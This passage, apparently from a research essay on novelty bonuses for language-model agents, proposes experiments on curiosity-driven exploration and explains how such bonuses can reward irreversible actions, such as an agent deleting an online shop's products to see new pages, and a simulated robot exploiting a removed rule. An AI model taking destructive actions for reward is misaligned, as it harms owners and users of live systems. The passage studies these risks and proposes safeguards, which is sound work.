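| Task finished, prompt states that nothing more scores | Finishes | Finishes | Enters | Enters |
| As above, but the agent has already seen the room | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes | Enters |

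Agents trained without a bonus provide the baseline in each situation, since any model might enter a room because the prompt mentions points. A bonus-trained agent would show evidence of novelty seeking if, when nothing scores, it entered the unseen room but not the familiar one more often than the baseline agent did. If the second group did this and the third did not, developers could also take the simple precaution of stating in the prompt when the bonus applies.

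An experimenter could measure how strong the preference is by moving the door further away. Suppose each step subtracts one-fortieth of the reward for success, and most agents enter the room when it is four steps away but not when it is eight. Seeing the room is then worth between 0.1 and 0.2 times the reward for success to those agents.

It would also help to record what the agent does inside the room. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, 2022) describes a simple agent whose curiosity has a definite target and ends once it is satisfied. Such an agent would look around the room and then stop exploring, while one that seeks novelty in general would go on to the next door.

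If 5% of baseline agents entered the room, about 140 test episodes per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The researchers would also need several training runs per group, because episodes from one run show only what that run happened to learn. They should also read the transcripts, since an agent might open the door to check whether the task was really complete.

### Novelty from actions that cannot be undone

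Most novelty bonuses don't depend on whether an action can be reversed. Deleting a file, sending an email or placing an order usually brings up a message or page that the agent has not seen before, and the agent gets a bonus for it as it would for any other new message or page.

Destructive actions can earn larger novelty bonuses than harmless ones, because they make familiar pages new again. Suppose an agent manages an online shop with 40 products and has already seen its main pages. Under exact matching, looking at the product list again earns nothing. If the agent deletes a product, it can earn bonuses for seeing the confirmation, the list of 39 remaining products, and the front page with a gap in it. Deleting another product changes these pages again, so the agent can keep earning bonuses until the shop is empty. A duplicate-observation penalty would not reward the deletions, but it would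 let the agent revisit each changed page without a penalty. A code-coverage bonus would mainly reward the first deletion, because later ones run mostly the same code.

The agent may never learn that deleting the products does harm. Training environments normally reset after each episode, so all 40 products are back the next time. The agent's reward doesn't reflect the damage unless the task reward depends on the deleted products.

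Nobody seems to have measured how often a novelty bonus leads language-model agents to take irreversible actions. Models already take some irreversible actions without a bonus. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models on a box-pushing puzzle with a hidden score that reflects irreversible side effects, and all four scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden score than on the visible reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe a project that rewarded a simulated humanoid robot for finding new ways of moving, classified by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the robot could not move with both feet in the air. When they removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall, it dropped to the ground and pushed itself along on its hips. This did no damage in a simulator, but it could have broken a real robot. Rewarding novelty favours outcomes that nobody has planned for, and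 these are the least likely to have safeguards on a live system.

It is safest to train the agent on a private copy of the system that a program can restore, as Nica and colleagues did with GitLab. If an agent has to train on a live system, its account should not have permission to delete, pay or send anything without a person's approval. Reducing the reward does not replace these safeguards, because the agent can still stumble on a harmful action while exploring.

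An agent gets to most of GitLab by creating an account and a project, so rewarding only the pages it can reach without changing anything would be too strict. A more practical rule would reward what the agent finds after creating something that the program can later remove, but not changes that the agent's deletions cause on pages it already knows.

Restoring the copy protects the data during training, but it can also teach the agent that deletion has no consequences, and the agent may then delete things in a live system. Irreversible actions in the copy therefore need an explicit penalty larger than the reward they bring. In the shop, with a bonus of one-fortieth of a success for each new page, each deletion earns the agent about 0.075, so it would still gain from deleting if the penalty were 0.05.
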